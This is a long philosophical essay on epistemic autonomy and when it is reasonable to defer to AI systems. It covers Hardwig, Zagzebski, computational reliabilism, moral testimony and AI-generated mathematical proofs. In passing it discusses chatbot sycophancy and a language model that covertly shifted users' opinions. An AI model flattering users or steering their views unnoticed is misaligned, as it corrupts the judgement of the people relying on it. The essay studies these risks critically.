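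The second condition has also drawn criticism. In a review of the book, Tweedt points out that a device which rewired Truetemp completely could make him drop beliefs in response to counterevidence. His beliefs would then be autonomous by the definition, though Carter says they are not. Tweedt would remove the condition and look only at a belief's history. But then a belief that began as an implant could never become a person's own, however carefully she examined it later, and the same might apply to much of what people absorb in childhood.

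Sylvan, in *On the Autonomy of (Some) Knowledge*, doubts that knowledge needs a separate autonomy condition. On the philosopher Ernest Sosa's account, to know something is to have a belief whose accuracy comes from one's own competence. The accuracy of Truetemp's belief comes from the device, so this account already explains why he lacks knowledge. Carter's main point still holds in a different form, since a reliable process that bypasses a person's judgement still does not give that person knowledge. Sylvan also questions the example of the twins. If Beth's mind is identical to Ann's, then Beth too now holds her belief through her own rational capacities, and the brainwashing is an odd part of her past, like an upbringing she did not choose. This objection leaves it unclear whether planted beliefs are always a loss.

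### Autonomy within a skill

People rarely gain or lose autonomy in every domain at once, so Buijsman, Sarah E. Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, study it within a particular domain, such as diagnosing patients or choosing whom to hire. They divide autonomy in a domain into competence, the skill to make informed judgements, and authenticity, the capacity to form values and preferences that are one's own.

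Competence in their sense includes knowing when to doubt the tool. When radiologists see that a patient has failed to hold her breath during an MRI, they pause the scan because they know the image will be inaccurate. AI systems seldom give such signs. Their users often cannot tell which cases the system handles well and which it is likely to get wrong, so they do not know when to stop relying on it and think for themselves. This complicates the idea of an ability in reserve, because a doctor may be as skilled as ever at diagnosis, yet her skill will not help the patient if nothing prompts her to use it.

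As a minimal test of authenticity, Buijsman and colleagues propose that a person must be able to become aware that her values have shifted. Otherwise she cannot judge whether the change suits who she is. They cite an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model that favoured one side. Participants tended to take the model's side both in their posts and when researchers asked for their opinion afterwards. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it agreed with their existing view, and 30 per cent when it did not. The experiment shows that people can take on a slant without being aware of it, but it covered one topic over a short period, so it cannot show that anyone's central values change in this way.

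Like Sharma and colleagues, Buijsman and colleagues accept that people can lose some skills, such as mental arithmetic, without much harm. They worry more about people losing their ability to make decisions and their control over their own values. Lost skills may return, sometimes simply because the AI is taken away. A changed value is harder to repair, because the person would use the new value to decide whether anything needs repair.

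They also discuss a case in which a person's thinking is unharmed. NarxCare is an American system that estimates whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted, and it can mistakenly count painkillers the patient bought for a pet. Doctors who prescribe more than it advises risk being labelled overprescribers and may lose their licences. A doctor who notices the mistake but follows the system's advice anyway has lost professional autonomy. She keeps her cognitive autonomy, at least until she stops looking for mistakes she is not free to correct.

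### Four hard cases

The four notions give different answers about the same people.

| | Works it out alone? | Governs the inquiry? | Beliefs and values their own? | Keeps the ability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student who copies a correct proof | No | Only in choosing the source | Yes | Only if she could already prove it |
| A driver who follows satellite navigation | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on practice |
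| A patient who trusts a doctor | No | Yes, if the trust has good grounds | Depends on who weighs the risks | Never had it |
| A reader whose opinions come from a recommender | Seems to | Mostly not | Doubtful | Yes |

The student who copied the proof has a true belief, and it may well be justified if she used a good textbook. It is also her own belief by Carter's definition. But she failed to acquire the ability that the exercise was meant to develop. Matheson describes another student, Dana, who at first accepts a rule of logic only because her professor vouches for it. Dana initially defers as much as the copying student did, but she keeps working at the rule until one night she sees why it holds.

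The driver is autonomous by most of these criteria. He has chosen where to go, he has seen the navigation system work hundreds of times, and he will ignore directions that are obviously dangerous. Whether he could find his way without the system depends on his past experience, so two drivers who behave identically on the road may differ greatly in their ability to navigate unaided.

Medical patients show most clearly that autonomy does not require working alone. Brown, in *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy*, argues that depending on experts does not in itself threaten a patient's autonomy, although the limits of doctors' expertise complicate the real situation. One complication is that medical decisions involve values as well as facts. Suppose a treatment would probably add six months to a patient's life but leave her too tired to see her grandchildren. The doctor can tell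 her the odds, but knows no better than she does what those months are worth to her. If he decides that for her too, he takes on the role of Kant's pastor as well as the physician's. The research project behind the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Epistemic Autonomy* starts from a similar idea, that deferring to others about facts seems much less problematic than deferring to them about values.

Of the four people, the reader looks the most like someone thinking for herself. She compares articles, argues with friends and reaches conclusions that nobody dictated to her. But a recommender system has chosen which questions she thinks about and which evidence she sees. Buijsman and colleagues cite research on recommenders that promote polarising political material early on, which makes users more likely to accept later recommendations. It is unclear whether she is autonomous under Carter's definition.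 The system does not bypass her reasoning, though it may put her in a poor position to reason well. She could give up her opinions if she met good evidence against them, but whether she ever meets it depends largely on the system.

Governing one's own inquiry is the notion of autonomy that comes closest to what people could lose by relying on AI. Requiring people to work alone is too strict, because a patient who relies on a doctor would not count as autonomous. Almost any chatbot user would qualify if autonomy only meant holding beliefs that nobody planted, so that definition is too lenient. But governing an inquiry depends partly on these other notions. The values that guide it must be the person's own, or someone else is directing it. The person must also keep enough ability to check and revise their beliefs, though how much they need varies by subject.

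### Why it is worth having

One reason to value autonomy is accuracy. As the caffeine example shows, this is a poor reason for a novice to trust her own answer over an expert's, but it is a better reason to know something about the grounds for a belief. Matheson imagines Bill, who believes on good authority that butter is healthier than margarine and then hears that a set of studies was seriously flawed. Because he does not know whether his source relied on those studies, he cannot tell whether to change his mind. An AI system might be able to tell him, but he would have to think of asking. Even a failed attempt to work something out can help. In another of Matheson's cases, Carl reads up on climate change and cannot follow the statistics. He still believes the scientific consensus, but he may come away with a better grasp of the debate and of his own limits.

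Responsibility is a different kind of reason for cognitive autonomy. A landlord might turn down an applicant because a screening program gave her a low score. The program may be accurate, and he may have good grounds for relying on it, but if she asks why he refused her, he can cite only the score, and she has nothing to dispute. Sanford Goldberg, in a definition Matheson quotes, describes an autonomous thinker as someone who can say how her reasons bear on her decision. That standard matters when one person's judgement affects somebody else, though nobody needs to meet it for a hockey statistic from the radio.

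Autonomy may also be worth having for its own sake. According to Tweedt's review, Carter says its value lies in the relation between people and their beliefs. Autonomous beliefs are ours in a way that planted ones are not, and we make ourselves thinkers by forming them. This explains why a life like Truetemp's seems impoverished even if every planted belief is true. But it will not persuade someone who values being a thinker only as a way to get things right.

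Such a person might hold that only true beliefs matter. Matheson presents the case for this view by comparing inquiry to baking. An amateur who wants an elaborate dessert to turn out well should let Martha Stewart make it, because the amateur's help will add nothing and may get in the way. Likewise, people who want the truth should leave inquiry to whoever is best at it.

The comparison supports less than it seems to. Matheson points out that deferring and thinking are compatible, since a person can accept the expert's answer and then try to work it out, as Dana did. Wanting the truth is a reason not to prefer one's own conclusion to the expert's, but it is no reason to avoid thinking, except that thinking takes time. Dana also gained understanding, which no expert could have had on her behalf.

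The aim of having true beliefs also doesn't determine which questions a person should think about. A recommender system could give someone nothing but true beliefs about celebrities while she never considered whether to leave her job. Someone who defends truth as the standard could reply that only important truths count. But which truths are important depends partly on what a person cares about, so the defender would then have to say whether those concerns must be her own.

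Sylvan offers an argument that even this defender might accept. Sylvan treats truth as the basic value in matters of belief, and explains the value of rational belief as a way of respecting truth. Sylvan argues that other people can make someone desire a thing but cannot make them genuinely value it. If so, a person whose thinking is not autonomous can have true beliefs but cannot value truth in having them. Carter replies that an autonomous belief might show a respect for truth that was not itself autonomous, but Sylvan denies this.

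None of this refutes someone who cares about having true beliefs but not about valuing truth. Such a person would accept an implant that reliably supplied every important truth and allowed no second thoughts. Many others would hesitate, though some might hesitate only because they doubted the device would work. For anyone who would accept it without regret, a loss of autonomy is bad only when it leads to error or leaves someone unable to answer for a decision. To persuade them, the erosion argument would have to show that reliance on AI does one or the other.

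## When it is reasonable to depend on a machine for knowledge

Relying on AI need not lead to error. Long before computers, people depended on sources they could not check, and usually did better that way than they would have alone. Philosophers use the term "epistemic dependence" for having to rely on another person or system for knowledge or beliefs. They worked out when it is reasonable by thinking about human experts, and their conclusions only partly apply to machines.

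### Hardwig's case for deferring

Hardwig begins *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) with things he believes without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could look into any one of these but not all, because "intellect is too small and life too short".

Hardwig considers an expert, A, who has good reasons to believe some claim, and a layperson, B, who lacks those reasons but has good reasons to think that A has them. B might know, for example, that A has spent years studying the question. Hardwig concludes that B's belief is rational, even if B could not carry out the research, judge its quality or follow A's explanation of it. He reasons that otherwise people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew.

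Like the critics of epistemic egoism, Hardwig thinks nobody can work everything out alone, and he calls Kant's rule of thinking for oneself a "romantic ideal". Asking other experts about an expert only adds more people to rely on. A patient may object to a diagnosis, but she has to let doctors decide whether the objection is any good, because she lacks the training to tell.

Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years preparing the equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data. Five groups in different places then went through millions of pictures to isolate 47 events. Nobody could have finished the experiment alone before better methods made it obsolete, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had reached a given number in the paper. According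 to Hardwig, either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the team knows it and its members should say "we know" instead of "I know".

Hardwig holds that B has no evidence for A's claim itself, only evidence that A knows what he is talking about. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that experts depend on one another but rejects this "no-evidence thesis". Almassi seems right. If a doctor's diagnoses are usually correct, her diagnosis gives the patient reason to think the disease more likely, just as a thermometer reading does for a fever. On this view, a machine's answer can be evidence too. But B also trusted A because A had investigated the matter and had reasons. It is unclear whether a machine has reasons in that sense, so the case for deferring to one has to rest much more on its record of accuracy.

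Hardwig says a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more to a layperson than to another expert, who can test the argument directly. If the best experts disagree, the layperson should suspend belief or admit to choosing without adequate grounds.

### Replacing one's own reasons

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues for the Preemption Thesis in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*. As Jäger (2016) summarises it in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, someone who learns that an authority believes a claim should adopt the belief and replace all her earlier reasons bearing on it with the fact that the authority believes it.

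Zagzebski (2017) explains in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* that people cannot step outside their own minds to test their faculties, so they can only trust those faculties and use them as well as possible to reach the truth. Someone who does this will often conclude that another person is more likely to be right than she is. Deferring to that person then follows from her own judgement and is not blind obedience.

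The main argument for replacing one's own reasons with a source's answer appeals to track records. On this argument, if a source is right more often than its user, she will do best by always adopting its answer. Whenever her own reasons lead her to a different answer, she gives up a more reliable answer for a less reliable one.

The main objection to replacing one's own reasons with an authority's word is that this may throw away good reasons. Dormandy (2018), in *Epistemic Authority – Preemptive Reasons or Proper Basing?*, argues that believing something on both grounds can serve truth just as well, and sometimes better. Jäger objects that, on Zagzebski's view, a student who has proved a theorem and then hears that her teacher accepts it would have to give up the proof as her reason for believing it. Lackey (2016), in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, argues that neither adding an authority's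 word to one's own reasons nor replacing them with it is right as a general policy. Hexsel defends a narrower version of Zagzebski's view, on which a layperson may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

### Who is right when they disagree?

Suppose a user and a machine answer the same 1,000 yes/no questions. The user is right 70 per cent of the time and the machine 95 per cent. Their errors are independent, so the machine is no more likely to be wrong on the questions she gets wrong than on those she gets right.

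| | User right | User wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right | 665 | 285 |
| Machine wrong | 35 | 15 |

They disagree on 320 questions, and the machine is right on 285 of these:

(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) = 0.285 / 0.320 ≈ 89%

If she always adopts the machine's answer, she gets 950 right. If she tosses a coin whenever they disagree, she gets about 825. She should overrule the machine only when she is more likely than the machine to be right, for instance because she knows something relevant that she has not told it. This supports the track-record argument.

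But her own answer is still useful evidence. When her answer and the machine's agree, they are right on 665 of 680 questions, or 98 per cent. A user who discarded her own view would put the machine's chance of error at 5 per cent every time, although it is about 2 per cent when the answers agree and 11 per cent when they disagree. That difference could affect whether she asks for a second opinion before an operation. So a user who follows Zagzebski's rule will usually get the right answer, but Zagzebski's critics are right that she ignores evidence about how far to trust it.

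Now suppose that on one topic the machine's reliability falls to 60 per cent and the user does not notice. She and the machine disagree on 460 questions in 1,000, and the machine is right on only 180 of those, or about 39 per cent. Deferring to the machine, which used to serve her well, now gives her 600 right answers when she could have had 700 by herself. The problem might not show in the machine's overall record. A machine that is right 60 per cent of the time on one question in twenty, and about 97 per cent of the time on the rest, still scores 95 per cent overall.

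Her one clue is that the rate of disagreement has risen from 32 to 46 per cent. To see this she must keep working out her own answers, and she would need about a hundred questions to tell the change from bad luck. Even then she would not know whether she or the machine had got worse. Knowing the subject helps more. An accountant who has heard that a tax rule changed last month will distrust an answer based on the old one, even if she would have to look up the new rule herself. Spotting a risky topic takes some knowledge, but less than answering every question in it. Independent testers can also find topics the machine handles badly, if they test what she wants to ask about.

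### What changes when the source is a machine

*Talking and Thinking with AI* (Centa Strahovnik and Strahovnik, 2025) draws on the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber's idea of epistemic vigilance, which describes how people spot unreliable speakers. Listeners consider whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, whether the claim fits what they already know, and whether the manner of speaking suggests honesty. A chatbot produces complete, coherent answers that resemble an expert's, usually without the debates and assumptions behind them. Fluency is some evidence of knowledge in a person, because few people can talk smoothly about tax law without having studied it. It is much weaker evidence in a language model, which can write just as fluently when it is wrong. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus) compares the ways people judge more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new problem.

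Lange (2025) shares Buijsman and colleagues' worry that AI systems give few signs of going wrong. He writes in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that they do not show hesitation or self-doubt. That is too strong for current chatbots, which often express uncertainty, but a user still has to find out whether a chatbot is wrong more often when it sounds unsure.

#### Sincerity and accountability

On most philosophical accounts, testifying means intending to tell somebody something. Bell (2026) notes in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that present AI systems probably have no such intentions. Their answers are therefore at most like testimony. This alone is no reason to reject them, since people reasonably rely on thermometers, which have no intentions either.

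Accountability is a more serious difference. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from a widely held view about research teams like Hardwig's. On this view, scientists who cannot check each other's work need to trust one another, not just rely on one another, and such trust is possible only between agents who can answer for what they do. Each of the 99 physicists could be asked about their part of the experiment, and any who cheated would have risked their career. If an opaque AI system does part of the work, nobody can answer for its results in this way.

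The ability to sue a company over its product only partly replaces a human expert's accountability, because the company's engineers usually cannot explain why the system gave a particular answer. Accountability gives experts a reason to be careful, and extensive testing might provide similar assurance about a machine. But accountability also means that somebody owes the patient an explanation when things go wrong, which testing cannot provide. Hardwig's other grounds for suspicion apply more to the maker than to the machine. A chatbot has no colleagues to protect, but its maker has commercial interests, and users can seldom tell whether those interests influenced an answer.

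#### Opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defines a process as opaque to a person who does not know everything in it that bears on whether its result is justified. Building on this definition, *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) analyses opacity as a failure of access and surveyability, meaning that the person cannot get at all the steps and could not check them all in the time available. A tiny program that prints "hello world" is not opaque to someone who understands the computer's circuits. A process is *essentially* opaque if no human, with finite time and mental capacity, could access and check all its steps.

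Large language models are opaque in this stronger sense. Their developers can record every multiplication behind an answer, but nobody could work through the record and see why the model produced that answer. Human experts are partly opaque too. A doctor, for example, may recognise a rash without being able to list the steps. Lange replies that experts work within shared methods, so others can at least partly reconstruct their reasoning.

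A chatbot will give reasons if asked, but these are more generated text and may not describe how it reached its answer. This hardly matters for a mathematical proof that a separate program has checked, because the proof is sound however the machine found it. But a forecast, or a judgement about a faint shadow on a scan, may come with no reasons that anyone can check in this way, and then the user has little besides the system's record of accuracy to judge it by.

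#### Shared errors and training to please

A mistaken doctor misleads her own patients, but a fault in a popular model may mislead everyone who asks about the same thing. A second opinion from another assistant is also less useful if both are built on the same model, because they may repeat the same mistake.

Training can make a system's errors depend on its user's as well. Bell lists sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, among the features that bear on whether relying on it is justified. In the worked example, suppose the user states her answer first, and the machine switches to it on half of the questions where they would otherwise have disagreed. The machine's accuracy falls from 95 per cent to about 83 per cent. The two now agree on 840 questions but are right on only about 683 of them, so the chance that an answer they agree on is right falls from 98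 per cent to 81 per cent. She could avoid this by asking the question before revealing what she thinks.

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and that difficulties in training make it plausible that such systems will not be reliably truthful. If both happen, how convincing an answer seems will be an especially poor guide to whether it is right.

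### Is reliability enough?

Durán and Formanek accept that most computation in science is essentially opaque, but deny that this makes it unreasonable to believe the results. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that scientists may believe the output of a reliable process without being able to survey its steps. They developed it for computer simulations, and named four sources of reliability:

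- verification and validation, which test whether the program solves its equations properly and whether its results fit the world;
- robustness analysis, which tests whether results survive changes in the model's assumptions;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- the knowledge of experts who build and use the simulation.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the view to machine learning. A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives true outputs most of the time. To make it reliable, its makers must draw on what Durán calls reliability indicators, which include its technical performance, the scientific practice behind it, and scrutiny by the communities that use it. He compares this with trust in a microscope, which rests on the laws of optics, trained observers, and a scientific community able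 to reject a bad observation.

Durán argues that a high test score is not enough to justify believing a machine's output. Durán's example is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". By Durán's account it was right about 95 per cent of the time. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the first result was not just due to the network being able to fit any labels. Durán still denies that the network's output could justify believing that someone is a criminal. Facial features alone are not a reason to believe it, and researchers can also artificially raise accuracy through their choice of data and settings.

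The test set was also misleading because about two-fifths of the people in it were wanted or convicted. Suppose the network were right about 95 per cent of people in each group, and the police used it on 10,000 people of whom 100 were criminals. It would correctly flag 95 of them and wrongly flag 495 other people, so only 16 per cent of the people it flagged would be criminals. A system's score on one set of cases may therefore be a poor guide to its performance on another.

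*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) raises a version of this problem for computational reliabilism. When a doctor and an AI system disagree about a diagnosis, a reliabilist might tell the hospital to follow whichever is more reliable. But the paper points out that their reliability can be compared at many levels of abstraction, with different results. The system might do better across all patients, while the doctor does better with patients over eighty, or with the rare condition in question. Reliability alone does not determine which comparison matters. Developers may also update the system in ways its users cannot follow, so its past record may no longer show how reliable it is now.

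These objections show that "reliable" is too vague until somebody specifies the task, the cases and the version of the system, but they do not show that users must see inside the machine. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) seems to allow for this. In its version of computational reliabilism, reliability gives people only defeasible reasons to use an output, meaning that further evidence can overturn them. Public debate, expert criticism and stress tests help keep a system's reliability open to challenge.

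Durán's account is also difficult to apply in practice. It sets out for scientists what makes a belief justified, but somebody choosing a chatbot needs to know whether those conditions hold. She will usually have to take the word of testers and regulators, who form a chain of authority like the one Hardwig describes, with a machine at the end. This can work well for a device that does one job, such as measuring blood sugar, but it is harder for a chatbot that answers questions on almost anything, because no tester can cover every subject.

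### Can a machine be an epistemic authority?

In a 2025 paper, Rico Hauswald argued that an AI system can hold the position that Zagzebski gave to human experts. The standard view is that an authority knows or understands much more about a subject than a novice does, and many philosophers deny that language models know or understand anything. Yet people relate to these models much as they relate to experts. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, lists the three options Hauswald considered: deny that the models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition of an authority. Hauswald chose the third. On his account, a user who defers to such a system treats its outputs as strong enough signs of the truth to adopt the beliefs they suggest.

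Mizrahi objects that language models are "bullshit machines" and that nobody can hold them responsible for what they produce. In philosophy, bullshit is speech produced without regard for whether it is true. But a source can be reliable without any regard for truth, as a thermometer is. A model's accuracy depends on whether training and testing have tied its outputs to the truth, which is reasonable to question when the model was trained partly on approval. The objection about responsibility is stronger, for the reasons Koskinen gives, though it counts more against calling the machine an authority than against using its answer.

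Other critics emphasise understanding. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that AI systems lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires, so people have no duty to follow a system just because it predicts accurately. They would instead give the title of expert to the combination of a person and a system that she has successfully made part of her work. A radiologist who knows when her software tends to fail fits this description, but a patient who types symptoms into a chatbot does not, because she contributes none of the missing understanding.

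Defenders reply that the critics have misread the comparison between AI and experts. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) say it was meant to show only that AI may be a source of authority and trust, not that AI is an expert. They add that a thing might be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Bell doubts that redefining "authority" helps anyone decide what to rely on. He recommends treating an AI system as if it were a human witness for a particular question, while keeping track of where the comparison fails.

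Much of this dispute is about what to call the machines. Lange asks the more useful question of what a user should do with an answer from a system that has earned the title. He rejects the AI version of Zagzebski's thesis, partly because a doctor who replaced her reasons with an unexplained verdict would have no reasoning left to build on. Instead she should treat the output as one weighty reason among others. By default she defers, but she should hold back or reconsider if any of four conditions applies:

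1. The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself.
2. There is evidence of bias or repeated errors.
3. A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
4. She has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

In the worked example, the machine that falls to 60 per cent on one topic meets the first of these conditions, and perhaps the second, but only if the user knows about the drop. In practice, Lange is closer to Zagzebski's defenders than his terms suggest, since a limited version of preemption such as Hexsel's also leaves some room for disagreement. Unlike them, Lange wants the user to keep weighing her own reasons even when she defers.

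Lange argues that this protects expertise, because people have to stay mentally active to notice when a condition applies. He is claiming that they ought to do this, not predicting that they will. A doctor whose system is right week after week may stop looking for exceptions, and experiments in which people follow wrong advice give some reason for concern. Lange concludes that few current systems will easily qualify as authorities. Narrow tools come closest, such as medical imaging software that has passed rigorous clinical trials and lets doctors question odd results.

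### Changing one's mind later

Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, asks how AI affects people's ability to revise their beliefs. He adapts an example about Claire, who grew up among racists and came to believe that white people like her are superior. She later learns that no scientific evidence supports this and wants to stop believing it.

Coeckelbergh describes three ways AI could make it harder for Claire to change her mind. Propagandists could use it to identify her and send her racist material. Recommender systems could keep her among people who share her old belief, without anyone intending it. AI could also make statistics the default form of knowledge, for example by showing her a correlation between skin colour and success in her society without its causes. Claire would still be free to change her mind, but keeping the belief would be easier. He compares this to a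 supermarket that displays some products prominently, so that fewer customers buy the others even though they still can.

Coeckelbergh argues from an imagined case and does not measure how often such things happen. He also writes mainly about machine learning in social media. A chatbot could make Claire's task easier, since she could ask what explains the correlation and quickly get an account of discrimination and inherited wealth. But she would have to ask, and a system that tends to agree with its users might give her the answer she grew up with. Coeckelbergh recommends education that exposes people to varied sources, regulation of manipulative uses of AI, and efforts to reduce the inequalities of power behind them.

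His concern also bears on whether people should replace their own reasons with a machine's verdict. Like Matheson's Bill, who could not tell whether flawed studies undermined his belief about butter, someone who keeps only the verdict has little basis for judging new information. For example, if a chatbot's answer in March is that two medicines are safe together, and its answer in June is that they are not, a user who kept only the first verdict cannot tell whether researchers have found a new danger or a software update has introduced a mistake.

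## Having an answer and understanding it

A person can have good reason to believe something on authority without understanding it. Suppose the woman with the faithful adviser, who cannot tell whether a loan is expensive, wants to borrow £10,000 and has two offers at 8 per cent interest. One costs about £313 a month for three years and the other about £156 a month for seven. The adviser tells her that the three-year loan is cheaper overall. Her belief is rational by Hardwig's argument, and it is true, since she would pay about £1,300 in interest instead of £3,100. But she may not understand why the loan with lower monthly payments costs more.

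The Oxford philosopher Alison Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities. Suppose one fact explains another, as the longer term explains the higher cost. On Hills's account, someone who understands why the loan costs more can usually:

1. follow somebody else's explanation of it;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. work out that the loan costs more from the fact that it runs for longer;
4. draw the right conclusion in a similar case;
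5. give the right explanation when told only that the loan costs more;
6. give the right explanation in a similar case.

The adviser could tell her in one sentence that interest builds up for longer on a longer loan. She might remember it and still be unable to use it. For example, she might conclude that short loans are always cheaper and turn down a seven-year loan at 2 per cent, on which she would pay only about £725 in interest. People can pass on an explanation as easily as an answer, but the listener does not automatically gain the ability to use it.

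### Deferring on moral questions

Hills argues that deferring is worse on moral questions than on factual ones. Suppose a manager knows that an employee keeps making mistakes, that she is ill, and that he promised her time to recover. He asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to dismiss her. It answers yes, so he keeps her on. He has done the right thing, but he did it because of the chatbot's verdict, not her illness or his promise. In *Are the problems of moral and aesthetic testimony a unified problem*, Routley (2024) summarises Hills's argument that people who defer like this do not gain moral understanding, which they need for virtue and for their actions to have moral worth. The borrower loses nothing comparable, because all she wants from her choice is a cheaper loan.

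Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, discusses other reasons why trusting moral testimony might seem wrong: there may be no moral knowledge to pass on, or relying on other people's moral views may damage one's character. The first reason is too broad, since it would count equally against moral views that people reach by themselves.

A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), grants that testimony gives at best knowledge and that moral understanding matters for virtue, but argues that this makes relying on testimony less than ideal rather than bad. This seems right about the manager. If he cannot work out the answer himself, ignoring reliable advice will not give him understanding, and the employee may lose her job. Hills's argument gives him a strong reason to keep thinking after he hears the advice, but a weak reason to disregard it.

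In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa objects to the list of abilities. Sliwa argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's emphasis on giving and following explanations leaves out what people learn from first-hand experience. Someone who has been ill at work may see at once what the manager owes his employee, yet explain it badly. But even on Sliwa's account, the manager lacks understanding if he can find out what is right only by asking.

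### Proofs that nobody has digested

With loans and moral advice, it is hard to separate the lack of understanding from the risk that the answer is wrong. This is easier in mathematics, because a computer can check a whole proof. In Lean, a programming language for checkable proofs, a person or an AI system writes the theorem and every step of its proof as code. A checking program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. People still have to check that the code states the theorem they meant. If it does, they can rely on the theorem even if nobody has followed the argument.

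An AI-written formal proof may explain very little to a human reader. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long. The Lean version that Anthropic's Claude produced in 11 days in 2026 is 13 million lines long, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*.

That autumn, AI systems also proved famous open conjectures, much faster than mathematicians could absorb the proofs. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times reported in *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* that the 166-page paper contained little of the explanation mathematicians usually provide. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts, which resolved 90 of the top 500 open problems on one ranking. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI*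 that the model mostly worked from a single prompt and averaged three hours' computing per solution.

In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge announced the proof in a four-page note with a link to Lean code. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand, according to a news report quoted in *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Anthropic went further with Valiant's conjecture, a 1979 problem about the limits of efficient calculation, by publishing Claude's proof with a notice that no human mathematician had checked it, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

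### The four-colour theorem and Thurston

Mathematicians had faced a milder version of this in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They listed many arrangements of countries and showed that if any maps needed a fifth colour, the smallest would have to contain at least one of these arrangements. A computer then checked every arrangement and found that a map containing it could need five colours only if some smaller map did too. So no such smallest map exists, and four colours are always enough. People could follow this strategy, but there were too many cases to check by hand.

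The proof was controversial, but the American mathematician William Thurston thought this had little to do with doubts about whether it was correct. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), he attributed the controversy to "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof". He compared this to the experience of people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 primes, then find that they did not really want the list. In his view, mathematicians succeed to the extent that they help people think more clearly about mathematics, and theorems are only part of how they do it.

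Thurston had learned this partly from his own mistake. As a young man he quickly proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, because he assumed that other mathematicians wanted answers. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field and advising students to stay away from it. Thurston thought interesting questions remained, but his papers were hard for outsiders to follow, and he had left others little chance to understand the subject for themselves or get credit for new theorems. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he tried to convey how he actually thought about them, sending notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people.

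This is one person's account of one field, and Thurston was partly defending himself, because Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his work as an example when they criticised speculative mathematics. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) says readers often forget this context. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn praised his essay but complained that it drew attention away from whether published results are reliable. Lean largely removes that concern about reliability for the proofs it checks. The foliations story is still useful evidence because it suggests that answers can arrive too fast for a community even when a human supplies them.

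### Is solving problems only a proxy?

Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, made an argument much like Thurston's in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight, because nobody could have found it otherwise. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. Supervisors also gave students problems mainly to develop their skills. If machines supply the solutions, the number of solved problems may rise without people understanding more. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, compared this to dropping someone on the summit of Everest from the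 air.

Some mathematicians disagreed, including Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal. Gowers agreed in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that people learn from working on problems, whether or not they solve them. When he was about 11, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he discovered patterns in the differences between successive powers and understood that topic much better when his teachers covered it years later. He objected to treating understanding as the only proper goal. Some mathematicians, including Gowers, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means, and the letter might seem to imply that they are wrong. His objection doesn't contradict the medallists' factual claim, since people who care most about solutions also used to gain understanding while looking for them.

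*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains replies by M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, and Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind. Doğan accepted that understanding matters most but pointed out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for producing papers. Nguyen went further, arguing that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood and that some human proofs are too long for any one person to absorb. If so, building on a machine's proof would be nothing new.

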